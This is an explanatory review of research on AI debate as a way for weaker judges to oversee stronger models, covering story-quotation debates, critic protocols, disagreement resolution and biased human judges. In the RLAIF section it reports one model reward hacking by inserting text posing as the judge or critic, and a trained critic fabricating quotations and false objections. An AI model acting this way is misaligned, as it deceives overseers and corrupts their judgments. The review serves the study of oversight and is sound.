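A verified quotation gives the judge a claim they can check in place of one they would have to take on trust. The debaters then argue about what the words mean and whether they are relevant to the question. Michael and colleagues published four sessions on a single question in which this happens. They chose the sessions as illustrations, so the sessions don't show how often debates go this way.

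The story, *The Cool War*, is a farce about a Russian spy called Pashkov and his American rival, Colonel James, who have surgery to look like each other. The question is why Pashkov sold small arms to two Cuban agents. The correct answer is that he wanted to use them as scapegoats for his own plans, and the wrong answer is that he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans.

In the debate between two people, the debater for "trouble" had a strong quotation from just before the sale, when Pashkov tells the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." The debater for "scapegoats" quoted a later passage in which the arrested Cubans complain that "a fat little Russian" framed them. The judge overlooked a mention of arms in that passage and moved to 70% for "trouble". After the debater for "scapegoats" protested, the judge reread it and moved to 60% for "scapegoats".

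The same debater then quoted a sentence in which Pashkov leaves an invoice he has taken from the Cubans on the front seat of a stolen car. The judge had asked the other debater to quote the arms sale in full, and that extract showed Pashkov slipping the invoice into his pocket. The judge noted that all the evidence for "scapegoats" came later in the story and that the opponent had not contested it, and finished at 99% confidence.

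By then nobody could dispute what Pashkov said to the Cubans, or that he took the invoice and planted it. But none of the quotations included his reason for selling the arms. He took the invoice before selling the Cubans anything, which suggests he already had a use for it, though he might also have wanted to cause trouble for the Americans. The judge had to infer the motive, and described the conclusion as a feeling about how the plot would twist.

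Two GPT-4 debaters agreed on most of these facts but did not resolve their dispute. Both kept quoting the line about disturbances, which one read as cover for Pashkov's own scheme and the other took literally. Both accepted that he had planted the invoice, which the debater for "trouble" described as another way to cause chaos near the United States. Neither mentioned that Pashkov left the car at a hospital in Stockholm. The judge called the exchange circular and finished at 65% for the correct answer, up from 60% at the start.

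The councillor could have the same problem, because a line from the town's report would settle the figure for takings but not whether it proves anything about the main street.

### Genuine but selective

In a third session on *The Cool War*, a human consultant argued for "trouble" with no opponent and repeatedly quoted the line about disturbances. The judge was suspicious and asked for a plot summary, the first and last 500 characters of the story, and whatever an opposing debater would use. The consultant admitted that the Cubans were caught with arms but said it would be hard to make a case out of that.

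The judge read the line in which Pashkov pockets the invoice but never saw the one in which he plants it, although the consultant quoted a passage that begins fewer than thirty words after the planting. All the verified quotations were genuine. After eleven turns the judge chose the wrong answer with 60% confidence, while remarking that the consultant might be hiding evidence.

Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. Khan and colleagues reviewed the consultancies that their human judges got wrong and found that in 74% of them, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from the consultant.

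A persistent judge can sometimes find the correct answer even when the consultant argues for a wrong one. In a session on another story, *Muck Man*, the consultant argued that people have their bodies altered for life on other planets mainly to gain superhuman powers. The judge used the quotations' position numbers to find gaps between them and asked for the missing words. The judge learned that high pay had attracted few workers, so a law let convicts shorten their sentences by volunteering. This pointed to the correct answer, which was about labour and reduced sentences. Michael and colleagues call this outcome atypical.

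An opponent who has read the story knows which sentence the other side left out and can quote it. This saves the judge work. Debates between people averaged 2.7 rounds, compared with four for consultancies, and revealed only about 3.5% of the story.

The opponent's power to quote also helps with claims that no quotation can prove. In one of Parrish and colleagues' examples, a writer argues that bounty hunters never appear in the story. Proving this would take the entire text, but the opponent could disprove it by quoting a single sentence about bounty hunters, and has every reason to do so. If the opponent doesn't, the judge has some evidence that the claim is true. Michael and colleagues suggest that their debaters quoted slightly less per round than their consultants did because a claim needs less proof when a well-informed opponent leaves it unchallenged.

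Debate with trustworthy quotations works only if the debater with the correct answer finds the right passage. In 67% of the debates that Khan and colleagues' human judges got wrong, that debater had chosen quotations poorly, which was the most common fault. Michael and colleagues found a similar fault in 46% of the debates their judges got wrong. In a quarter of them, the judge had also stopped after one round, before either side could reply to the other's quotations.

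Better debaters and more patient judges should reduce these errors, but they would help less when the answer depends on the overall meaning of a story. Khan and colleagues considered the correct answer hard to demonstrate with quotations in 26% of the debates that judges got wrong.

A quotation can also settle the disputed fact without settling who wins. One question about the story *Rx* asks for the specialities of two doctors, with "blood" and "brain" as one answer and "unknown" as the other. A debater quoted lines showing that they practised medicine and surgery, so neither answer was right. The two sides then argued about what the question writer was thinking, because these experiments treat the answer marked correct in the dataset as the ground truth.

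### When the judge can see everything

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether debate still helps when nothing is hidden from the judge. They used nine sets of questions. Three came with an article that only the debaters could read. Five had no article and covered mathematics, logic, general knowledge and science, and one used images that everyone could see. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued both sides, and the judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro and three weaker models.

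When the article was hidden, judges did better with debate than with consultancy or on their own, except for Gemma 7B, the weakest model. But every judge did best when it could read the article, so on these questions debate was an inferior substitute for reading.

On the text questions where nothing was hidden from the judge, debate still beat consultancy. But compared with answering alone, debate clearly helped only one judge, GPT-3.5 (p = 0.037). Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no reliable difference, and Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse after reading a debate. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge the questions with images, and its accuracy on those did not differ reliably from answering alone.

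The gain shrank partly because the judge's unaided answers were harder to improve on. A judge who has not seen the article is often close to guessing, so almost any genuine information helps, whereas a judge given a mathematics problem already has all the information and can try to solve it. In their own earlier trials, Khan and colleagues had found that debate did not improve on a judge's unaided answers to general-knowledge questions. They point out that such a judge can ignore the debate and rely on its own knowledge.

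Debaters also lose their best tool, quotation, when they argue about a mathematics problem. They can end an argument about what happened in a hidden story by quoting a line, which the judge needs no skill to accept. In mathematics they can offer only reasoning, and the judge was chosen because its reasoning is weaker than theirs. Kenton and colleagues also suspect that judging a debate may be an unfamiliar task for models, because developers tune them mainly to answer questions directly.

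Much of the benefit in the story experiments came from passing information to a judge who lacked it. An opponent can still be useful when nothing is hidden. Kenton and colleagues studied sessions where the stronger model argued for the answer it would have given anyway, which was correct for 84% of the text questions without an article. Judges were much better at noticing its wrong answers when it faced an opponent than when it argued alone, though the opponent also made them somewhat less likely to agree with its right answers. Researchers have since returned to questions where the judge sees everything, as in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*.

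### Evidence for every factual claim

Khan and colleagues expect that useful debates will rest on evidence the judge can verify, such as trusted sources, data or experimental results. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* (2023), Samuel Bowman, who worked on the story experiments at New York University and Anthropic, wants to require debaters to give such evidence for every factual claim that reasoning alone cannot establish. They might link to a scientific paper, or provide a program that the judge can run to see whether it does what they promised.

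The judge should stay at 50% if one debater is clearer, more cooperative and answers every objection but has not given fully satisfactory evidence. Bowman accepts that many debates would then end without a verdict, as long as the verdicts judges reach are right. He considers the evidence rule and the opponent partly redundant safeguards, but wants both because a judge checking a lone argument would need almost infallible reasoning.

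The judges in Michael and colleagues' experiment were too confident in some of their answers, even with verified quotations. In debates between people, they were right only 88% of the time when they gave an answer at least a 95% chance of being correct. Bowman finds this kind of error worrying because it persisted after months of practice and discussion.

Results from training the debaters are more encouraging. Bowman describes early trials at Anthropic in which Claude 2 learned to win debates about the same stories, with each side making one long argument to an AI judge. The judge became more accurate as training went on, although Bowman says the absolute scores were "still not great". The debaters gained about 100 points on the Elo scale used in chess, which corresponds to beating their untrained versions 64% of the time. *Empirical Progress on Debate* (Michael, 2024) reports a later experiment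 with trained Llama models. Of the methods compared, only debate made judges significantly more accurate as the models became better at arguing.

The experiments use stories, in which a quotation from the narrator usually settles what happened. Characters can lie, but there are no facts outside the story for the narrator to get wrong. With real records, the judge also needs some reason to trust the source, as courts do with documents and exhibits. A genuine quotation from the neighbouring town's report shows only what the town published, and its officials may have miscounted. A sentence in a scientific paper may also be false.

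Other premises, such as how many drivers will switch to the bus, have no record to quote. A can cite surveys and figures from other towns, and B can question whether they apply. A councillor who followed Bowman's rule and found neither case fully satisfactory would stay at 50% but would still have to vote.

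## Debates on expert questions where the judge sees everything

Even with every study of exhaust fumes on the desk, the councillor might be unable to tell which model is right about asthma. This is called a capability asymmetry, where the debaters and the judge see the same material but the debaters understand it better. Debate was meant for problems like this, yet in Google DeepMind's 2024 experiments it gave most judges no clear advantage over answering alone. Three studies from 2026 examine what determines whether debate helps.

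### A critic who may agree

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal used 976 competitive programming problems and the 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. In each puzzle, a solver works out from a few examples how one grid of coloured squares turns into another, then applies the rule to a new grid. The judge saw the problem and the proposed answer, but only the experimenters had the tests and target grids that showed whether the answer was right.

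Each debate had four steps:

1. One model, the proposer, writes an answer.
2. A second copy of the model, the critic, reads the answer and says whether it agrees.
3. Both make two rounds of speeches, each without seeing the other's speech for that round.
4. A weaker model decides whether the proposer's answer is correct.

The critic can agree with the proposer, so neither model has to argue against its own assessment. The comparison is with consultancy, in which the same proposer argues without a critic.

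Elasky and colleagues scored the judges with macro-F1, which penalises a judge for approving everything. For each of the two verdicts, F1 = 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*), where *TP* counts the times the judge gave that verdict rightly, *FP* the times it gave it wrongly, and *FN* the times it wrongly withheld it. Macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores. If 70 answers out of 100 are correct and the judge approves all 100, it is right 70% of the time, but its F1 is 0.82 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is only 0.41.

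The table gives the gain from debate in hundredths of macro-F1. Its last two columns show how often judges who reached the right verdict had checked something themselves.

| Debaters | Judge | Problems | Gain over consultancy | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Grids | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
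| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Grids | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate clearly helped the first three judges, although the first judge's gain fell to 7.3 points with simpler instructions. The last two differences could be due to chance, but the experiment might have missed a real gain of three to five points. Where debate helped, the share of all answers that were wrong but approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while judges rejected correct answers about as often as before.

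### Claims to verify and testimony to summarise

Elasky and colleagues give two conditions for a gain. The critic must be better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, and the judge must treat the critic's statements as claims to verify. A judge who accepts or rejects those statements on the critic's word only summarises them.

Both pairs that showed no gain failed the first condition. The gpt-oss critic was slightly worse at classifying answers than its judge was when the judge saw only the answer, and the smaller Qwen critic was only 0.7 points better than its judge.

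Two programming problems illustrate the second condition. One asks for a tree, a diagram of *n* points branching from a single root, whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. (A subtree is a point together with everything below it.) The proposer's program treated every total from *n* up to a certain maximum as possible. Without a critic, the judge, Qwen3.5-35B, worked through the examples printed with the problem and approved the program. In the debate, the critic argued that the total can never be less than 2*n* − 1. The judge then tried a case that neither debater had run, three points with a total of 3. The smallest possible total for three points is 5, from a root with two points directly below it (subtrees of sizes 3, 1 and 1), so the judge rejected the program.

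In the other problem, the proposer's program printed 4 for the input 0, when the right answer was 1. The critic named that input but misreported what the program printed. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, could have followed the three-line program step by step. Instead it wrote a table that included a special rule for 0, which the program did not contain, and ruled with 99% confidence that the critic was mistaken.

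Claude Opus measured the checking rates by reviewing transcripts for signs that the judge had done its own work, such as tracing a program or building a test. When gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3-4B saw only the answer, they checked it in 67% and 61% of the correct verdicts reviewed, respectively. When they also saw the critic's first message, the rates fell to 16% and 25%. Nobody checked Claude's classifications by hand, but the drops are too large to be sampling noise.

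It is less certain that checking caused the gains. Both conditions failed in the same two of the five pairs, so the results cannot show whether each is necessary. A judge that deferred to a better critic without checking would also have outscored a judge working alone, and the three judges that gained finished within three points of their critics' scores. When Elasky and colleagues replaced Qwen3.5-35B with a judge as strong as the debaters, the advantage of debate fell from 14.0 points to 3.3, because the stronger judge did much better without a critic. Debate seems to have let the weak judge assess the answer about as well as the critic could, though checking would matter more if the critic were lying.

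Rebuttals had no measurable benefit. In the three successful pairs, judges who read the whole debate gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time as judges who read only the answer and the critic's first message. There is little left to argue about once the critic has named an input that breaks the program and the judge has tried it.

### Checking only what follows from the premise

The grid puzzles show how a false premise can get past a judge who does check. The proposer's rule is a premise, and the grid is supposed to follow from it. In 89% to 100% of the cases where judges approved a wrong grid, they had accepted the rule and checked only whether the grid followed from it. Elasky and colleagues call this "frame inheritance".

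In one consultancy, Claude Opus 4.6 described the output as four copies of the input, two of them flipped. The judge, Opus 4.5, compared some of the rows, found that they fitted this description, and approved a grid with 165 wrong squares. One of the puzzle's examples contradicted the rule, but the judge had not tested the rule against that example. In the debate on the same puzzle, the critic objected that the grid contained the input twice, then dropped the point. The judge checked the objection against all five examples and rejected the grid.

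An opponent therefore helps with a false premise by giving the judge a reason to test it. Critics often fail to do this. When they approved a wrong answer, they had usually accepted the proposer's framing of the problem too.

Some debates went wrong because the question was faulty. In earlier debates that Elasky and Nakasako ran on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks, judges approved 90% of the programs that failed the official tests, compared with 30% when they saw only the answer. A largely automated review later found faults in 57% of the tasks, the most common being a specification with more than one reasonable reading. One task asked for a series of dates and described both ends of the range as "inclusive". Both debaters wrote programs that gave ten dates for 1 to 10 January, but the test accepted only nine. The judge sided with the debaters, and this was scored as a mistake.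 No argument about the program could have settled what the test's author meant, so the researchers reworded the specification to match the test.

### Advisers who can change their minds

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, by Jiang, Chen and colleagues, proposes a different protocol in which two advisers try to settle their disagreement before the judge decides. The researchers took three sets of very hard multiple-choice questions, most of them at graduate level, and kept 620 questions on which two models disagreed and one was right. One pair of advisers was GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and the other was GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking. The main judges were two much weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B.

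The protocol, called disagreement resolution, works like this:

1. Each adviser answers the question independently and lists its reasons.
2. Each reads the other's answer and reasons, lists every conflict between them, and says who has the stronger argument on each one. It can also call a tie.
3. Each keeps its answer or adopts the other's, restates its reasons, and rates its confidence as low, medium or high.
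4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until they agree, for at most five turns.
5. The judge reads both final positions and chooses an answer. It may reject one on which both advisers agree.

The aim is to find the crux, the narrower point on which the disagreement depends. Jiang and colleagues define it as a "disputed premise, inference step, or subquestion", so the protocol treats premises and inferences alike. They do not report how many cruxes of each kind there were, or whether the advisers settled one kind more reliably than another.

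Their worked example is a puzzle that asks how to make 24 from the numbers 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each exactly once, and which of five values appears along the way. Claude chose 3/7, because (3 + 3/7) × 7 = 24. GPT-4o chose 6, with a muddled argument built on 3 × 7 + 3 = 24. On the first turn each adopted the other's answer, and on the second they swapped back. On the third, Claude noticed that GPT-4o's sum left out one of the 7s, and GPT-4o moved to 3/7. The judge confirmed the answer. The crux was whether the sum used all four numbers, which anyone can check by counting. (The same judge also got this question right after an ordinary debate.)

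Across all the questions, judges were right 62.1% of the time with disagreement resolution and 49.2% with debate. They were right 57.0% of the time when the two advisers argued without reading each other's arguments, and 19.6% with no help. Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of advisers, judge and question set. It helped weak judges most. With GPT-4o and Claude as advisers, the weakest judges scored 6.3 points higher with disagreement resolution than with debate, while stronger judges scored about three points higher with debate.

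### Who settled the disagreement

The advisers did nearly all of the settling. Both pairs reached agreement on at least 96% of the questions in each set. When they agreed, GPT-4o-mini adopted their answer 363 times out of 365 with one pair and 242 times out of 242 with the other. Jiang and colleagues derive a formula for the judge's accuracy which, leaving out two small corrections, is:

P(judge right) ≈ P(both advisers end on the right answer) + P(advisers still disagree) × *q*

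Here *q* is the judge's chance of picking the right adviser when the advisers still disagree. If they disagree on 2% of questions, replacing a judge who guesses at random with a perfect one raises accuracy by one percentage point.

The 62.1% figure therefore mostly reflects how accurate the advisers were before any discussion. The better adviser in each pair was initially right on 64.6% of these questions, so a judge who always took that adviser's first answer would have done slightly better than the protocol. Jiang and colleagues also ran a version in which each adviser started out right about half the time. The twelve results average about 59% for disagreement resolution and 42% for debate. The discussions tended to favour the right answer, but by a modest margin.

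The debates sometimes favoured the wrong answer. On questions from Humanity's Last Exam, the hardest of the three sets, judges advised by GPT-4o and Claude were right only 38% of the time. The two advisers almost always agreed in the end and the judge almost always followed them, so they must have settled on a wrong answer about three times in five, although one of them had started with the right one. Jiang and colleagues call these cases "agreement traps". When the same two advisers argued separately, judges were right 57% of the time. The advisers' confidence was little help in spotting the traps, because it was usually high even when they were wrong.

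The judge could have overruled the advisers, but its instructions were to rely on coherence "rather than subject-matter recall". That is reasonable advice for a judge who knows little about the subject, but an argument from a false premise can still be coherent. For example, one question describes a treatment that makes cells skip part of a damaged gene, and asks which of four structures, including R-loops, the treatment does not involve. A judge who has never heard of R-loops can check whether the advisers' reasons fit together, but not whether they have described R-loops correctly.

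Jiang and colleagues also assume that the advisers follow their instructions and reason reliably. They accept that a dishonest adviser would threaten this protocol as much as it would threaten debate. The assumption matters because debate was designed to cope with advisers who might mislead. GPT-4o changed its answer in 86% of its moves. About three-fifths of those changes were from wrong to right, and the rest were from right to wrong, so a dishonest partner who never gave way might often have persuaded it.

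If two honest air-quality scientists discussed the asthma studies and agreed on an answer, the councillor would have good reason to accept it, but would still be taking the premise on their word.

### Training debaters to win

The models in these two studies argued without special training. Training would reward them for exploiting the judge's mistakes. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a critic limits this exploitation in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model's reward is an AI judge's approval. Reward hacking means gaining that approval by exploiting errors in the judging instead of doing the task better.

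The researchers trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. The model plays both Alice, who writes a solution, and Bob, who criticises it in at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. The judge votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct. If six votes go to Alice, she receives a reward of 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25.

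Without Bob, Alice's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while the judge's approval kept rising. She had learned to add remarks that seemed to come from the judge or from Bob, and by 60% of the way through training, nearly all her solutions contained them. With Bob, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training directly on the answer key reached 77.3%, so adding Bob closed about 45% of the gap between training Alice alone and training on the answer key. The gain is only about two points, but the stability is valuable because nobody would know when to stop training on tasks with no answer key.

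Mathematics leaves less room than most subjects for disputes about premises. The facts are given in the problem, and the judge's instructions specified what else a solution could assume. Alice could use standard undergraduate results without proof, but the judge was to mark her answer wrong if she relied on a more advanced result without proving it. Bob's useful criticisms were therefore mostly about steps in her solutions. In one debate, Alice showed that a sum could not be less than about 3.62 and went on as if it could equal that bound. Bob replied that no permitted values of the variables reach it, and the judge worked through the algebra and agreed.

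A solution can still rest on a false premise if it misreads the problem. In one problem, a boss puts nine letters on a secretary's pile in numerical order during the day, and the secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. The secretary has typed letter 8 before lunch, and the task is to count the possible typing orders after lunch. Alice assumed that letter 9 would come first, followed by whichever of letters 1 to 7 were left, which gives 2⁷ = 128 orders. But the secretary may already have typed letter 9, or the boss may deliver it after the secretary has typed some of the others. If *k* of the first seven letters are left, there are *k* + 2 possibilities where Alice counted one, and the total is 704. Alice produced this solution in training without a critic. The judge accepted her assumption, confirmed that 128 followed from it, and ruled in her favour.

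Bob sometimes disputed the reading of a problem too, often without good reason, for example by questioning whether the numbers should be real or complex. The ordinary judge seldom sided with him when he did this. Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its responses to under fifty words. Bob learned to make up quotations and to claim falsely that Alice had misread the problem, and this weaker judge often believed him. A program like the one in the story debates could have caught the invented quotations, but it could not have decided whether Alice had read the problem correctly.

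Letting Alice reply to Bob made the weakened judge more reliable and her solutions more accurate. Elasky and colleagues found no such benefit from rebuttals, but their critics weren't trained to win. Rebuttals may help more when the critic has learned to make convincing but false objections.

Kenton and colleagues also trained Bob with the answer key. He became reasonably good at telling whether Alice was right, but was slow to learn how to persuade the judge of the correct verdict. The judge may have been too hard to sway, or its votes too noisy for Bob to learn from. Either way, a critic can meet the first of Elasky and colleagues' conditions and still have trouble persuading the judge.

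The study's results are encouraging for faulty steps, but they give much less evidence about factual premises. The score depends only on the final answer, so a solution that reaches the right number from a false assumption counts as correct. The 150-word limit may also matter, because it leaves enough room to point out a bad step but little to explain why an unfamiliar premise is true. In early trials without a limit, Bob wrote at length and won almost every debate. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find it harder to tell plausible arguments from sound ones in subjects where nobody can verify the answer.

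### Premises that conflict

*AI Debate for Defeasible Reasoning* (2025), a one-person project completed in four weeks, used logic puzzles whose rules can contradict each other. In one puzzle, the first rule is that if the dove is in Turkey, it takes over the mouse's emperor, and the second is that if the dove has more than nine friends, it does not. The first rule overrides the second. The solver is told that the dove is in Ankara, but has to know that Ankara is in Turkey. The judge has to decide whether the given facts and rules prove a statement, disprove it or leave it unknown.

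After debates between two copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy as a judge was 68%, up from 46% on its own, while Gemini 1.5 Flash's fell from 61% to 51%. Haiku's gain is hard to interpret because judges working alone chose among three answers and debates presented only two, so a judge who guessed would improve from 33% to 50%. Gemini's drop is more informative because it did worse even with one fewer option. After debates between two copies of Haiku, Gemini was right only 47% of the time.

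In these puzzles, the author states which rule takes priority. With two conflicting studies of exhaust fumes and asthma, the councillor would have no such ranking and would have to decide how much weight each study deserves.

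## Debates on contested scientific claims before judges with prior beliefs

Few judges would come to that question without an opinion. A councillor who has long blamed traffic for children's coughs will probably rate the study that links exhaust fumes to asthma more highly than the one that finds no link.

Lord, Ross and Lepper demonstrated this tendency in 1979 with 48 students, half of whom supported the death penalty and half of whom opposed it. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deterred murder and the other that it did not. Students on both sides thought the study that supported their own view was better conducted and more convincing, a pattern psychologists call biased assimilation. After reading the same mixed evidence, both groups also reported holding their original views more strongly.

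People judge everyday arguments in much the same way. Deans-Browne and Singmann (2026), in *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality*, asked people how far they agreed with eight political claims and then had them rate an argument for each. People rated good arguments above bad ones, but their prior agreement with the conclusion could affect the rating more than the argument's quality did. In a related experiment, Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments*, included some arguments that contradicted themselves halfway through. The 112 American participants rated consistent arguments 0.68 points higher than contradictory ones on a six-point scale. People who thought a conclusion extremely true rated the argument for it 1.2 points higher than people who thought it extremely false.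 Many of these claims were about what the law should be, so the effect of prior belief may be weaker for a factual claim such as "exhaust fumes cause asthma".

This can be rational, because what a judge already knows is evidence about whether a new study is sound. Suppose the councillor is 90% sure that the fumes cause asthma. Suppose half of all studies are sound and are right 90% of the time, while the other half are right only 50% of the time. The councillor should then give a study that finds a link a 62% chance of being sound, and one that finds no link only 26%. But the study that finds no link should still lower the councillor's confidence in the link from 90% to about 79%, and the one that finds a link should then raise it back to 90%. A councillor who read both and ended up 95% sure would be making the students' mistake.

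A judge may also have beliefs about the adviser. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied people who knew that an AI system was usually right. They gave 106 freelancers 48 hard questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. Everyone saw an answer from GPT-4 and could check it online, and half also received research questions from GPT-4 to guide their checking. The guidance gave no overall advantage. Both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answers after researching them, even when the answers were wrong.

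In an earlier trial by the same team, people who could talk to GPT-3.5 answered 69% of questions correctly, while the model alone scored 75%. People who also read the model's arguments for both answers scored 73%, which was not reliably different from the model's score. However, they saw only one round of arguments, with no rebuttals.

### Believers and sceptics on COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested full debates on judges chosen for their beliefs. They surveyed 650 people in the United States and selected 68. Half held mainstream scientific views about COVID-19, and the other half were sceptics who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks did not work.

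The judges decided whether claims such as "Pregnant women with coronavirus are at an increased risk of severe illness" were true or false, giving an answer and a confidence rating before and after each session. In a debate, two copies of GPT-4o argued for three rounds, and the judge could question either of them after each round. In a consultancy, the judge questioned a single copy. The debaters and consultants could cite web pages that the judges could not read. After removing incomplete and hurried sessions, the researchers had 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

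Overall, judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. The next table breaks down these results by judges' prior beliefs and shows the percentage of sessions in each row where judges switched from wrong to right and from right to wrong. The switching figures are calculated from the accuracies and how often judges changed their answers.

| Judges | Protocol | Right before | Right after | Switched from wrong to right | Switched from right to wrong |
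|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | Debate | 64.2% | 71.1% | 15.5% | 8.6% |
| Mainstream | Consultancy | 63.4% | 55.9% | 15.4% | 22.9% |
| Sceptical | Debate | 62.0% | 69.0% | 17.6% | 10.6% |
| Sceptical | Consultancy | 59.3% | 64.3% | 19.9% | 14.9% |

Debate helped both groups by about seven percentage points. Its advantage over consultancy was 15.2 points for mainstream judges but only 4.7 for sceptics, which could be due to chance (p = 0.2). The difference arose because consultants misled so many mainstream judges. A lone consultant corrected judges' mistakes about as often as a debate did, so the opposing debater mainly stopped judges from abandoning correct answers.

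Rahman and colleagues directly tested whether debate works better on people with mainstream views than on others, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.13). A result can be significant in one group and not in another without the groups differing reliably, so the study does not establish that debate works better on people with mainstream views.

The order of the experiment also favoured debate. The consultancies came first, and the researchers then picked 51 of the 68 judges for the debates, partly for engaging thoughtfully and explaining their reasoning well. These judges started at about the same accuracy, so they were no better informed, but they had more practice and may have been harder to mislead. This matters because most of debate's advantage came from judges not being misled.

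The sceptics were almost as accurate as the mainstream judges before they had any help, so their general beliefs had little bearing on the specific claims they judged. A person can be certain that the virus came from a laboratory and have no view on whether ferrets spread it in the same way as people. Judges also changed their minds about 60% of the time when a consultant argued against their first answer. Consultants who were right persuaded 75% of the judges who disagreed with them, and consultants who were wrong persuaded 51%.

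Judges who were sure of an answer were harder to persuade. Debate corrected 62% of the wrong answers that judges had held with less than 40% confidence, but only 33% of those held with more than 70%. The study therefore gives some reason to hope that debate can correct a weak belief about a scientific claim. It provides less evidence about a judge like the councillor, who has a firm opinion on the exact point in dispute.

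Rahman and colleagues also scored the judges' confidence with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. A judge who always said 50% would have scored 0.25, doing better than the consultancy judges and slightly worse than the debate judges.

### Judges who start with the wrong general belief

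*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, by Carro, Mester and colleagues, used claims that depend more closely on a judge's general beliefs. The researchers chose ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, including supersonic aircraft, quantum computers and mirror images of molecules found in living things. They first asked judges whether each development had happened. About half the judges in the sample were wrong, partly because the researchers dropped some responses to keep the groups balanced.

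Each judge then chose between two specific statements on the same topic. On supersonic aircraft, one statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market. The other was that the United States paid for exploratory research and then concluded that such flights were not viable. Someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed will naturally prefer the second. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated the statements for three rounds of up to 100 words each, and the judge chose again.

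Of the 92 people who judged these debates, 38 (41.3%) were right beforehand and 53 (57.6%) were right afterwards, a statistically significant improvement (p = 0.028). Among the 80 people who worked with a single consultant instead, the number who were right fell from 41 to 39, while their average confidence rose from 57% to 73%.

The final score of 57.6% after debates is not reliably better than chance, and with samples this small, the gap between it and the 48.8% for consultancy could also be chance. A group that starts below 50% would also improve if its members changed their answers at random. The debates helped judges tell which of their answers to give up, which is better evidence for debate than the final score. In the debates, 19 of the 54 who were wrong changed their answer (35%), compared with 4 of the 38 who were right (11%). In the consultancies, 41% of those who were wrong and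 44% of those who were right changed theirs.

The judges with the wrong general belief improved most. Only 9 of the 45 were right before the debate and 20 were right after it, so more than half were still wrong. Among the 47 with the correct general belief, the number who were right rose from 29 to 33. Neither group was large enough for its gain to be statistically significant by itself.

### Whether a correction carries over

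A judge who learns that supersonic airliners existed should be able to use that fact elsewhere. If the councillor learns from a debate about takings that some car trips disappear when a road closes, debaters shouldn't have to argue the point again in a debate about noise.

Carro and colleagues tested this with another 89 people. After a debate about American policy in the 1970s, for example, they asked the judge whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight and disrupted the market for supersonic travel, or involved a test flight and showed that such aircraft could not work. The debate had not mentioned the accident, but a judge who now believed that supersonic airliners had carried passengers would have a reason to choose the first answer.

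These judges were right 50.6% of the time on the question they answered before the debate and 58.4% of the time on a different question afterwards. The second question may have been easier, so the researchers compared the later score with the 50% expected from guessing. The difference was not statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval for accuracy of 49% to 67%.

The results suggest that the benefit does carry over, because judges scored about the same on a related question as other judges did on the question debated. But the interval for the difference between the two scores runs from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other, so the experiment could miss it if a correction lost most of its value when applied to a related question. A clearer test would give some judges a debate on an unrelated topic and ask everyone the same final question.

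### Model judges with borrowed beliefs

Both teams also used AI models as judges. Rahman and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer as if it were one of their human judges, with that person's age, education, politics and views on COVID-19. After debates, GPT-4o with a persona was right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew about the persona and 77.3% when they did not. The human judges were right 70.1% of the time, and GPT-4o without a persona was right 69.8% of the time.

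Giving GPT-4o a character did not make it judge much like the person it was imitating. It gave the same verdict as its human counterpart in 66% of debates when it had a character and in 68% when it didn't. Two unrelated judges with accuracies of 78% and 70% would agree about 61% of the time by chance. The higher scores do not show that a developer could use such models to find out how biased people would respond to a debate.

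Carro and colleagues had to account for models' existing knowledge of most of the technologies. Without special instructions, Claude Sonnet 4 picked the correct statement about 85% of the time before it received any arguments. The researchers therefore told it to adopt either the right or the wrong general belief about each topic. It was to respond from that point of view but revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons.

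| Belief given to Claude Sonnet 4 | Protocol | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Debate | 91.4% | 93.4% |
| Right | Consultancy | 92.0% | 75.0% |
| Wrong | Debate | 13.1% | 8.1% |
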